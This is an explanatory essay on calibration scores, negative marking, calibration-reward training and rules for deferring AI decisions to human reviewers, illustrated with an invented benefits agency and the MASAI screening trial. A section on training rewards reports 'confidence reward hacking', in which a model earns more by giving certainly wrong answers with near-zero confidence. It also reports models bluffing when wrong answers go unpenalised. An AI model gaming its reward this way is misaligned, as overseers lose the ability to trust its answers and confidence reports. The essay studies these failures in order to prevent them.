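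The Brier score penalizes a wrong answer given at 100% confidence only slightly more than one given at 99%, while under the logarithmic score a single wrong answer at 100% makes the average loss infinite. That severity may suit decisions where a confident error is a disaster, but in practice someone has to cap the loss, or one mislabelled case could determine the result of the whole test.

Proper scores penalize overconfidence, but an average over mostly easy cases can still hide it. The invented agency's system has an average Brier loss of 0.031. Suppose it reported 96% confidence instead of 70% on its 200 hardest claims, the change that would cost the agency a net 90,000 euros a month. The average loss would rise only to 0.035, which is easy to miss, but the loss on those 200 claims would rise from 0.29 to 0.46.

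### Negative marking

Some systems answer or abstain without reporting a probability. For these, Kalai and colleagues propose a marking scheme like those used in some exams. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence the buyer requires.

The formula for the penalty comes from making the test-taker indifferent at exactly t. With a chance p of being right, the expected score for answering is

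p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive if p is above t and negative if p is below it. Since abstaining scores zero, answering pays only above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but that is a slip.) Here are the expected scores for answering:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
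| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A system that is 80% likely to be right should therefore answer when the penalty is 3 and abstain when it is 9. The agency's threshold of 95% corresponds to a penalty of 19.

Some human exams have already used penalties for wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, as exam instructions do, so that one model can adapt to any penalty. Otherwise, whether a cautious model or a bold one does best depends on a penalty that neither was told about.

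They tried this in a 2026 experiment on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. When the instructions explained the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

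Stating the penalty also helped on its own. With 1 point off for each wrong answer, GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models didn't adapt enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

This matters to a buyer who can't retrain the model. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. The buyer asks for the model's confidence and puts the payoffs in the prompt, along with instructions to be truthful and humble. This is easy to try, but given those negative scores, an agency shouldn't assume that a model told to answer only when 95% sure will do so.

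### What a threshold throws away

Burns (2025) objects in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* that a threshold treats all answers on the same side of it alike. At the agency, a claim with 94% confidence and one with 50% both count as abstentions. A single threshold also ignores how the remaining probability is divided between wrong answers and "I don't know". Burns imagines two models that each assign 40% to the correct option. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". The second seems safer, but a score based only on the 40% would be the same for both.

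Burns's alternative takes the probability on the correct answer, subtracts the probability on wrong answers, and multiplies the result by one minus the probability on "I don't know". The model that leans towards wrong options gets −0.19, and the one that leans towards abstaining gets +0.12.

The objection is fair, but this remedy's formula rewards overconfidence once the system has decided to answer. Suppose a system has to choose between paying and refusing, and its preferred answer is right 80% of the time. If it puts 80% on that answer and 20% on the other, its expected score is 0.36. If it puts 100% on the preferred answer, its expected score is 0.60. Burns openly says that the aim is to encourage trustworthy behaviour, not to elicit calibrated probabilities, but an agency that relies on the number needs those probabilities.

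A neater way to preserve degrees of doubt is to ask the system for its confidence, work out what it would have scored at every possible threshold, and average the scores. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if every threshold counts equally, this average amounts to a reward for being right minus the Brier loss. The Brier score therefore tests confidence across the whole scale rather than at a single threshold. A system that is right 80% of the time but reports 99% loses points at every threshold between the two, because it answers where it should have abstained.

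### Training with calibration rewards

Developers can also build these scores into training. Many language models now learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the model's stated confidence has no effect on its reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on systems that choose among fixed options, predicts that a model trained this way will be overconfident.

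In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on 20,000 questions, many of which lacked some of the text needed to answer them. The reward was 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier loss. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.03 with this reward and 0.37 with the ordinary one. Accuracy barely changed (62.1%, against 63.0% with the ordinary reward). *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

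With the Brier version of this reward, a model can't gain by giving bad answers and honestly reporting low confidence in them. A calibrated answer with a chance p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so a better answer always has a higher average reward.

The logarithmic score doesn't have this property. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. Its expected reward with honest confidence is 0.5 minus a logarithmic loss of 0.69, or −0.19. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with confidence near zero, would earn about zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and find that it can happen on practical datasets. The Brier version is also vulnerable if its weight is more than 1. At a weight of 2, an honest answer with a 30% chance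 of being right earns −0.12 on average, less than the zero earned by a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence.

A system that can only pay or refuse a claim is safer in this respect, because it can't choose an answer that is certain to be wrong without first identifying the right one. The danger is greater for a system that writes free text, such as one that reads a claimant's income from a payslip.

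Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that punish slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence with rewards that do the reverse. The trained models tended to lean towards whichever error their reward punished less. An agency that fears wrong refusals more than extra reviews could ask its supplier for a reward that favours underconfidence.

Teaching a model to follow a stated threshold was harder. Wu and colleagues put a random threshold in each training prompt and applied the matching penalty, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was. It did much better when they trained it to report its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards.

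*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in the training method, which compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 9 affects the model no more than a penalty of 1. The researchers removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets so that the largest penalties didn't destabilise training.

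This produced the first single model that follows a stated accuracy target, but only loosely. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points below the highest target. The agency needs 95%, which is above any target tested.

More encouragingly, honest confidence doesn't require a very capable model. Wu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics and then tested it on SimpleQA, where its calibration error was about as low as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it got far fewer questions right. In OpenAI's example of why this is possible, a small model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in the language, while a model with a little ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

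### How current models do

The models in those experiments are old by December 2026 standards. For newer ones, the most useful public test is AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that only three leading models scored above zero at launch. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. But when GPT-5 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of abstaining. It was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions, for a net score of about −10.

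Scores have risen a great deal since then. Earlier in 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 44. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and is right on roughly 87% of those it answers. That accuracy is impressive for a test this hard but below the agency's 95%. The test is also lenient, since a penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would score about −29. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the instructions mentioned such a penalty, but we can't tell from the published score.

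The leaderboard also lists a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, at 4%. A low rate can be misleading, because a model can achieve it by hardly ever answering. The lowest rate on the older leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with little knowledge.

None of these scores measures how well a model judges rent claims. Recalling facts is a different task from weighing a tenant's documents, and a model may be much better calibrated at one than at the other.

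### Calibrated but useless

A system that pays every claim with 96% confidence is useless but perfectly calibrated, so its expected calibration error is zero. The agency's real system does worse on this measure, with an error of 0.012.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala says that calibration is only a weak form of accuracy. Averaging a detailed forecast over a group of cases keeps it calibrated but loses the detail. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper gives a more extreme example, a model that has no calibration error because it is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence.

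One of the methods Damani and colleagues used for comparison estimated confidence from the model's internal activity. Its calibration error was a respectable 0.10, but it gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Such a score would be of little use to an agency deciding which claims need human review.

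The Brier score handles this better because it rewards both calibration and telling cases apart. Always paying with 96% confidence has an expected Brier loss of 0.038, compared with 0.031 for the agency's system. So a buyer should compare every system with this kind of blanket answer and refuse to pay for one that can't beat it.

### When the claimants change

A system that is well calibrated on one set of cases can be poorly calibrated on another. The model that Damani and colleagues trained had a calibration error of 0.03 on questions like those in its training, but 0.21 on six other sets of questions. That was still the lowest error of the methods they tried on those six sets, where the model trained with the ordinary reward had an error of 0.46.

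This could happen at the agency. Suppose the system would pay 100 claims with 90% confidence, and 10 of them are invalid. A new scam then adds 10 invalid claims that look just like the others. The system still reports 90% confidence, but it is now right on 90 of 110 claims, or 82%. A new benefit rule or a wave of redundancies could have a similar effect. Honest training can't prevent this, so somebody has to keep checking results after the launch.

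### When nobody agrees on the right answer

All these scores can be calculated only if we know whether the system was right. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers, but many decisions about people have no such set. Suppose a benefit depends on whether a claimant is living with someone as a couple, and a friend sleeps at the claimant's flat four nights a week. Two careful officers may disagree, and no later event will show who was right.

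A supplier can still train a system on such claims by treating past decisions as correct. But then 90% confidence means a 90% chance that an officer would have decided the same way. If officers have been too harsh on some group of claimants, a perfectly calibrated system will confidently predict the same harsh decisions. Telling the reviewer that the system is "90% sure" the refusal is right would be misleading. Reporting how often officers disagree about such cases would be more honest.

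Sometimes there is a right answer but the agency never learns it. If it refuses a valid claim and the claimant doesn't appeal, its records show a normal refusal. A supplier that tests its system against those records will count the mistake as a success.

Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers. Kalai and colleagues note that these models sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which again rewards bluffing.

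### What to demand in an acceptance test

An acceptance test is the buyer's own check of a system before paying for it and using it. The agency should insist on running the test on its own recent claims that the supplier has never seen. It should also insist on getting the system's answer and confidence for every claim, because problems with the hardest claims may not show up in a supplier's average.

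The 99% band needs a large sample because the system should be wrong on only about 0.5% of claims there. Among 200 claims, that is one error, and a system twice as bad would make two, which is too small a difference to be reliable. Among 2,000 claims, the difference would be usable, at about 10 errors versus 20. The lower bands need fewer claims. If the system reports 80% confidence on 200 claims and gets 140 right instead of 160, that is very unlikely to be bad luck. So the agency might draw 2,000 claims from the top band and 200 from each of the other three, or 2,600 in all.

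It also needs better answers than a normal review provides. Reviewers who are right 97% of the time would make about 60 mistakes on the 2,000 high-confidence claims, which would hide the system's 10. Two officers could instead decide each claim separately, without seeing the system's answer. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 6% of the claims, or roughly 150, and both be wrong on only about two or three. A senior officer can fully investigate the disagreements. At 50 euros a review, this costs 260,000 euros plus the investigations. The system saves that much in one month compared with paying every claim unread.

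With those results, the agency can set the following conditions before it sees any scores:

- In every confidence band, accuracy is no lower than the stated confidence, allowing for chance.
- The average Brier loss, weighted to match the normal mix of claims, is clearly lower than that of paying everything with 96% confidence.
- The system defers no more than an agreed share of claims, here 20%. Otherwise a supplier could pass by deferring nearly everything.
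- Refusals meet the same standard as payments when the agency counts them separately, since a band's average can conceal wrong refusals.
- The results hold up in each local office and for each main type of claim.

Wu and colleagues suggest another pair of checks. At any threshold t, the system should be right more than t of the time on the cases it answers, and less than t of the time on the cases where it abstains, if made to answer them. These checks catch a system that abstains too readily, but they can miss overconfidence when most cases are easy. At a threshold of 75%, the agency's system would answer 9,800 claims and be right on 97% of them. It would be right on only half of the other 200, so it passes both checks. Yet the 400 claims to which it gives 80% confidence are right only 70% of the time. Each wrong answer loses 3 points at this threshold, so those answers score 280 − 360 =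 −80, while abstaining would have scored zero. The agency should therefore also look separately at the cases just above its threshold.

When officers don't agree on the answer to a claim, the agency shouldn't force them to settle on one just to score the system. It can put these claims in a separate group and require the system to defer most of them. High confidence on a claim that divides experienced officers is a warning sign, whichever answer the system gives.

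The contract should say that the test result applies only to the exact version the agency tested, including the prompt and settings, because even a sentence about penalties in the prompt can change how often a language model abstains. The agency should retest whenever the version or the benefit rules change. If the supplier won't release confidence scores for individual claims, the agency can't run most of these checks, and it shouldn't use that supplier's scores to decide which claims go unread.

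## Setting the rule for handing cases to a person

After a system passes its acceptance test, someone has to decide how confident it must be for its answer to stand without human review. The invented agency uses 95%. That figure follows from the costs of reviews and errors, so it should change when they do.

### Chow's rule

The basic rule comes from work that Chow published in 1970 on classifiers that can reject a case instead of classifying it. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek explain in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), such a classifier should reject a case whenever the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of rejecting. At the agency, rejecting a claim means deferring it. If the system's answer has a chance p of being right, letting it stand costs (1 − p) × 1,000 euros on average, while a review costs 50 euros. The agency should therefore defer when

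(1 − p) × 1,000 > 50

or in other words when p is below 95%. At exactly 95% the costs are equal and either choice is fine.

This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they err in 4% of cases, their errors add an expected 40 euros to the cost of each review, raising it to 90 euros and lowering the threshold to 91%. In general, the threshold is 1 − r/c − e, where r is the price of a review, c is the cost of an error and e is the reviewers' error rate.

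The new threshold doesn't change which claims the agency defers, because its system never reports a confidence between 90% and 99%. But reviewers now get 80 of the 2,000 deferred claims wrong, on top of the 40 errors among the automated ones, so the month's total cost is 220,000 euros instead of 140,000. The 1,400 claims in the 90% band are barely worth reviewing, since each review saves only 10 euros. If reviewers got 6% of those claims wrong, the agency would do better to leave them to the machine. Deferred claims tend to be hard, so the agency needs to know how often its reviewers err on those claims in particular.

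The p in the rule is the true chance of being right, which may differ from the confidence the system states. The difference matters only when it puts a claim on the wrong side of the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether a case stands at 88% or 96%. The agency's 80% band is overconfident, but this does no harm here because the agency defers the whole band anyway.

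### When errors cost different amounts

So far every wrong decision has cost 1,000 euros. Suppose instead a wrong refusal costs 2,500 euros, because some tenants lose their homes, and a wrong payment costs 500, because the agency can recover part of the money. If reviewers never make mistakes, the system should pay without review when it is at least 90% sure that a claim is valid (10% of 500 is 50). It should refuse without review only when it is at least 98% sure that the claim is invalid (2% of 2,500 is 50). A single threshold of 95% would be too strict for payments and too lax for refusals.

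When no reviewer is available, the unequal costs in these figures mean the agency should pay any claim with more than a one in six chance of being valid.

A limit on how many cases the system may reject implies a price for a wrong decision, and so does a confidence threshold. An agency that pays 50 euros for a review and refuses claims unread at 95% confidence is treating a wrong refusal as if it cost no more than 1,000 euros. Many agencies would rather not put a price on an eviction, and the 2018 paper uses such a limit so that nobody has to state the costs. It seems better to write the price down, so that claimants' groups can argue with it.

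Some reviews also cost more than others, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of Chow's rule in which each case has its own rejection cost. If a self-employed claimant's accounts take an hour to check, the review costs 250 euros, and the threshold for that claim drops to 75%. This minimises cost but gives people with complicated finances less protection from the machine's mistakes. A public agency could reasonably use the average cost for everyone instead.

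### When there are too few reviewers

Often the number of reviewers is fixed, and the agency has to fit its rule to that number. Franc and colleagues prove that this limit hardly changes the form of the best rule. The agency ranks cases by the expected loss from a machine error, sends them to reviewers from the top of the list until the reviewers reach capacity, and picks at random among any cases tied at the cut-off. This works even with badly calibrated scores, as long as they rank the cases correctly.

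Say the agency can afford only 1,000 reviews a month. It would review the 600 claims in the two lowest bands and 400 of the 1,400 claims in the 90% band. With perfect reviewers, this catches 260 errors and leaves 140. Compared with reviewing all 2,000 deferred claims, this saves 50,000 euros on reviews but causes another 100,000 euros of harm, which is a good argument for hiring more reviewers. The argument is much weaker if reviewers err 4% of the time, because the extra harm is then only 60,000 euros.

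An agency might instead set a target, such as at most 1% errors among automated claims, and automate as many claims as the target allows. The same ranking is optimal here, but it can produce odd results. The 8,000 high-confidence claims have an error rate of only 0.5%, so the agency could add about 444 claims from the 90% band and still meet the target. Each of those claimants would face a 10% chance of a wrong decision, which the target allows only because other people's claims were easy.

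Cases may also have to wait for a reviewer. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) add a cost for every waiting case. The cost of deferring a case then includes both the review and the extra waiting it causes later, so the best threshold depends on the length of the queue. If a backlog raised the full cost of deferring a claim from 50 to 200 euros, the agency's threshold would fall from 95% to 80%. The researchers tested such an algorithm with small language models on mathematics and medical exam questions. Accounting for the queue gave no benefit when the experts kept up with their cases, but it became essential once cases piled up.

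This is efficient but awkward for a benefits office, because the same claim might get a human decision in June and an automatic refusal in a busy January. When the queue grows, the agency could avoid the worst of this by lowering the threshold only for payments and letting possible refusals wait for a person.

### Learning to defer

All these rules treat reviewers as equally good at every case. But a phone call may settle one claim in two minutes, while experienced officers disagree about another. "Learning to defer", a line of research that began with Madras and colleagues in 2018, trains the system to account for these differences. Mozannar and Sontag developed it in 2020 with a separate component, the rejector, that decides who gets the case. Researchers train the predictor and the rejector together on past cases that record both the person's decision and the right answer.

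If the system is 90% likely to be right on each of two claims, accepting its answer costs an average of 100 euros per claim. The first claim lacks a payslip, and reviewers get 99% of such claims right after calling the employer. Deferring it costs 60 euros, made up of 50 for the review and 10 for expected errors. The second depends on whether two people live together as a couple, and reviewers get 85% of such claims right. Deferring it costs 200 euros, because expected errors add 150 to the same review cost. A plain confidence threshold of 91% would send both claims to a person, but a learned rule would send only the payslip claim.

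This is an improvement where people and machines make different mistakes. But it needs more data than most agencies have, because somebody must establish the right answer independently of the officer who decided the claim. An agency that buys a finished system also can't retrain the predictor, though it can still learn a deferral rule on top. The method would also let a machine decide a question about the couple's private life. The accuracy figures might support that, but they don't measure the claimants' interest in being heard.

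The reviewer's accuracy may also change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a method that uses the reviewer's accumulated workload as an input and trains the system to keep deferrals within upper and lower limits.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction is another way to decide which cases go to a person. The system produces a set of possible answers for each case, built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. If the set for a claim contains both "pay" and "refuse", the claim goes to a person.

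To build the sets, the agency needs past claims whose right answers it knows. For each one, it calculates an error score, which is one minus the probability that the system gave to the right answer. It then finds the cut-off that covers slightly more than 95% of these scores. For a new claim, the set includes every answer for which one minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the system is badly calibrated, as long as the new claims are like the old ones.

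Here is what happens if the agency sets the cut-off using its month of 10,000 claims:

| Target | Probability an answer needs to enter the set | Claims deferred | Automated claims decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 0 | 96% |
| 98% | 20% | 600 | 98.1% |
| 99% | 10% | 2,000 | 99.5% |

With a 95% target, the system defers nothing, because it is already right on 96% of claims. To get the same deferrals as Chow's rule, the agency would have to set the target at 99%. So a supplier's promise of "95% coverage" is a poor guide to how many cases a person will see.

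The guarantee is also an average over all cases, including deferred ones, and a set containing both answers always counts as correct. Accuracy on the automated cases can therefore fall well below the target. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, found such a gap in 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the task was to predict from the facts whether the Court had found a violation. Using ordinary conformal sets with a 95% target, the system automated 29% of the cases and got only 85.9% of those right. The Court found a violation in 89.8% of all the cases, so always predicting a violation would have been right more often overall.

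Saka then recalibrated the scores and set a separate threshold for each of the two outcomes, chosen to keep a statistical upper limit on errors among the automated cases. Accuracy on automated cases rose to 96.8%, and only 0.5% of all cases were both automated and wrong. However, the system automated just 14% of cases and left the other 86% to lawyers. It sent a person 96.3% of the cases it would have gotten wrong, but deferring 86% of cases at random would have sent about 86% of them.

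The limit also failed for the rarer outcome. When Saka repeated the test on random splits of the data, errors on "no violation" cases exceeded the limit 46% of the time, because there were too few such cases to set the threshold reliably. A benefits agency should expect the same difficulty with invalid claims, which are rarer still. (Saka's paper also tested two language models, but they scored only 200 of the cases, so the headline result apparently rests on a simpler model based on word frequencies.)

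### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

The best evidence that a score can safely direct human attention comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to Sweden's standard reading by two radiologists or to a procedure in which software determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 and above, the software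 also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at only after reading the unmarked images.

| Outcome | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

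The top two rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and show 29% more cancers detected with 44% fewer readings. The other rows come from the final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. The researchers decided in advance to accept the new procedure if it led to at most 20% more of these. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure met that limit.

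Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", citing 82 interval cancers with AI support against 93 without. That difference could easily be chance, and the confidence interval includes an 18% increase. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was not much worse on missed cancers, cut the reading work by nearly half, and found more cancers at screening. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use it.

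The design is more cautious than the agency's. The software never cleared a woman on its own, so a woman with a low score still had one reader instead of two. It's hard to tell which part of the procedure helped, because the radiologists got the scores and marks at the same time as the new division of work. All 16 radiologists worked at one centre, and only those with more than two years of experience could read alone. An agency that copied this design would have one officer check routine claims and two check risky ones, which at 50 euros a review would cost far more than its present system.

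### Delegating or assisting

MASAI showed radiologists the software's output, but that doesn't always help. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. (The measure of accuracy was agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.)

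Seeing the patient's history improved the radiologists' assessments, but seeing the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the radiologists adjusted their assessments towards the predictions. Confident predictions that nothing was wrong helped, while uncertain predictions made the assessments worse.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40%, and the AI also reports 40% because of the same shadow. The AI's estimate adds almost no new information, but the radiologist may count the shadow twice and become more worried.

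The researchers then used the experimental data to estimate the best way to assign each case based on the AI's prediction. For one common finding, they calculated that the best assignment would reduce errors and save about half the cost of the radiologists' time. It would give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI would decide nearly everything. At very high costs, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's help. No hospital has tried assigning cases this way.

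The two studies tested different kinds of assistance, so they don't really conflict. For most women, MASAI compared one assisted reader with two unassisted ones, and its software showed where to look. Agarwal and colleagues compared the same radiologists with and without a bare probability. A benefits officer who sees "refuse, 70%" next to a claim is closer to the radiologists in the second study, so the safer starting point is to let the officer decide a deferred claim from the evidence. The gain from clinical history also supports involving people who can find out what the data omit.

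### Confident errors

A confidence threshold does not catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. At the agency, 40 errors a month are in the 99% confidence band. Raising the threshold from 95% to 98% would catch none of them, and raising it above 99% would mean reviewing all 10,000 claims. Conformal sets have the same limit. The system pays 20 of the 400 invalid claims with 99% confidence, so the agency could not guarantee more than 95% coverage of invalid claims without deferring all 7,900 of the system's most confident payments.

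Better software may not help much. Earlier studies of the version used in MASAI found that 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers had a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. The other interval cancers had lower scores, for which MASAI would provide a single reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version scored 93.5% of screen-detected cancers at 10, up from 87.1%. The share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%, so the newer version mostly improved on cancers that people were already finding. Some of the interval cancers were probably invisible or absent at screening.

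Deferral can even prolong overconfidence. An agency that learns the right answer only when a person reviews a claim gets no information about the claims it automates. Saketos and colleagues note that a few lucky results can make a confidence level look reliable, after which the system stops deferring those cases and gets no evidence that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm guards against this by assuming the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence, so it defers more when evidence is scarce. They also assume that experts are always right, which is a strong assumption for a benefits office. The simplest protection is to also send reviewers a random sample of the claims the system is confident about.

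### Who gets deferred

Systems tend to give lower confidence scores to types of people who are rare in their training data. Suppose 1,000 of the agency's claimants have recently moved to the country and have short records. The system might defer 500 of them, and 1,500 of the other 9,000 claimants. Half of the newcomers would then wait for an officer, compared with one in six of the others, even though the same threshold applies to everyone.

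In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine this problem under British discrimination law, for systems that advise an official but withhold the prediction when it is too uncertain. They think a uniform threshold is unlikely to be direct discrimination, because uncertainty depends on many things besides a person's group. It could well be indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The disadvantage might be a longer wait, or a decision that depends more on which official gets the file.

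Some of the gap may be an artefact of miscalibration. A system can be well calibrated overall but underconfident about one group, so the agency defers those people for no good reason. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a claimant's case is stronger when recalibration could have fixed the problem. They also list separate thresholds for each group and "selective friction" as less harmful alternatives. Under selective friction, the official always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag when it is uncertain.

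They prefer the flag on legal grounds, because everyone goes through the same process and no information is lost. They admit it is doubtful that the flag leads to better decisions. An official may ignore it, or treat it as a reason to turn down someone the system would have accepted. The radiology experiment is also evidence against showing uncertain predictions, since those were the predictions that did harm.

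Deferring a case to a person delays a claimant whom the system would have paid, but it may help one whom the system would have wrongly refused. The agency should therefore compare groups on both waiting times and wrong decisions. If newcomers wait longer than others but are wrongly refused no more often, the agency should speed up reviews. Lowering the threshold for newcomers would also shorten their wait, but it would expose them to more machine errors.

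### What a lopsided queue does to reviewers

Deferral also changes the mix of cases a reviewer sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which one condition was rare. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with the rare condition.

The researchers then asked 226 people recruited online to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some saw an even mix and others saw a 90/10 mix. People did worse on whichever type was common. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were.

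This was surprising because research on airport screening and similar tasks has mostly found that people miss rare things. The researchers suspect that the participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the lopsided groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. Their explanation is tentative, and the difference in overall accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. The participants were amateurs who got no feedback, so trained officers may behave differently.

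The agency should still take the possibility seriously. On its figures, 1,700 of the 2,000 deferred claims (85%) are valid and should be paid. An officer who has approved twelve claims in a row may start to feel that a refusal is due. If this led officers to refuse one more of every hundred valid claims, they would wrongly refuse another 17 a month, at a cost of 17,000 euros.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, which takes almost no effort. Adding other claims to the queue is trickier. A random sample of the claims the system decided confidently would make the queue more lopsided, because nearly 99% of them are valid. It is better to add the 100 claims the system confidently refused, since about 80 of them are invalid and they are worth reviewing anyway.

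## Keeping the score from settling the outcome

Sending a claim to an officer doesn't mean the officer really decides it. The invented agency defers 2,000 claims every month, and for each one the officer's screen can still show the system's answer and confidence, such as "refuse, 70%". If officers just confirm what they see, the agency spends 100,000 euros a month on reviews and makes the same decisions it would have made without them.

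The system recommends refusing 300 of the deferred claims, and 180 of those recommendations (60%) are wrong. Good officers would reject the advice more often than they followed it. Only 120 of the recommendations are right, so if officers followed 285 of them, at least 165 claimants would lose money they were owed.

### How advice becomes a decision

Sometimes the score decides the outcome because it takes effect unless somebody objects. An officer who agrees presses a button, but one who disagrees has to write an explanation or find a supervisor. Neither takes long, but the officer has only 12 minutes for the whole claim.

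A sharp threshold makes small differences look large. Refusals with 94% and 96% confidence have nearly the same chance of being wrong, yet the agency's rule sends the first to an officer and lets the second take effect unread. The label "high risk" has a similar effect on a screen, because it makes an estimate of 61 out of 100 look like a finding. In Broward County, Florida, Cowgill found that defendants whose risk scores were just above a cut-off stayed in jail longer before trial than very similar defendants just below it (*The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion*, 2018).

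With a ranked list, the score settles the outcome for people whose files nobody opens. Suppose a recruiter gets 300 applications and has time to read only the 20 that the software ranks highest. The recruiter may read those 20 carefully and choose well among them, but the software has still rejected the other 280. An auditor who counted how often the recruiter overrode the software would miss those rejections.

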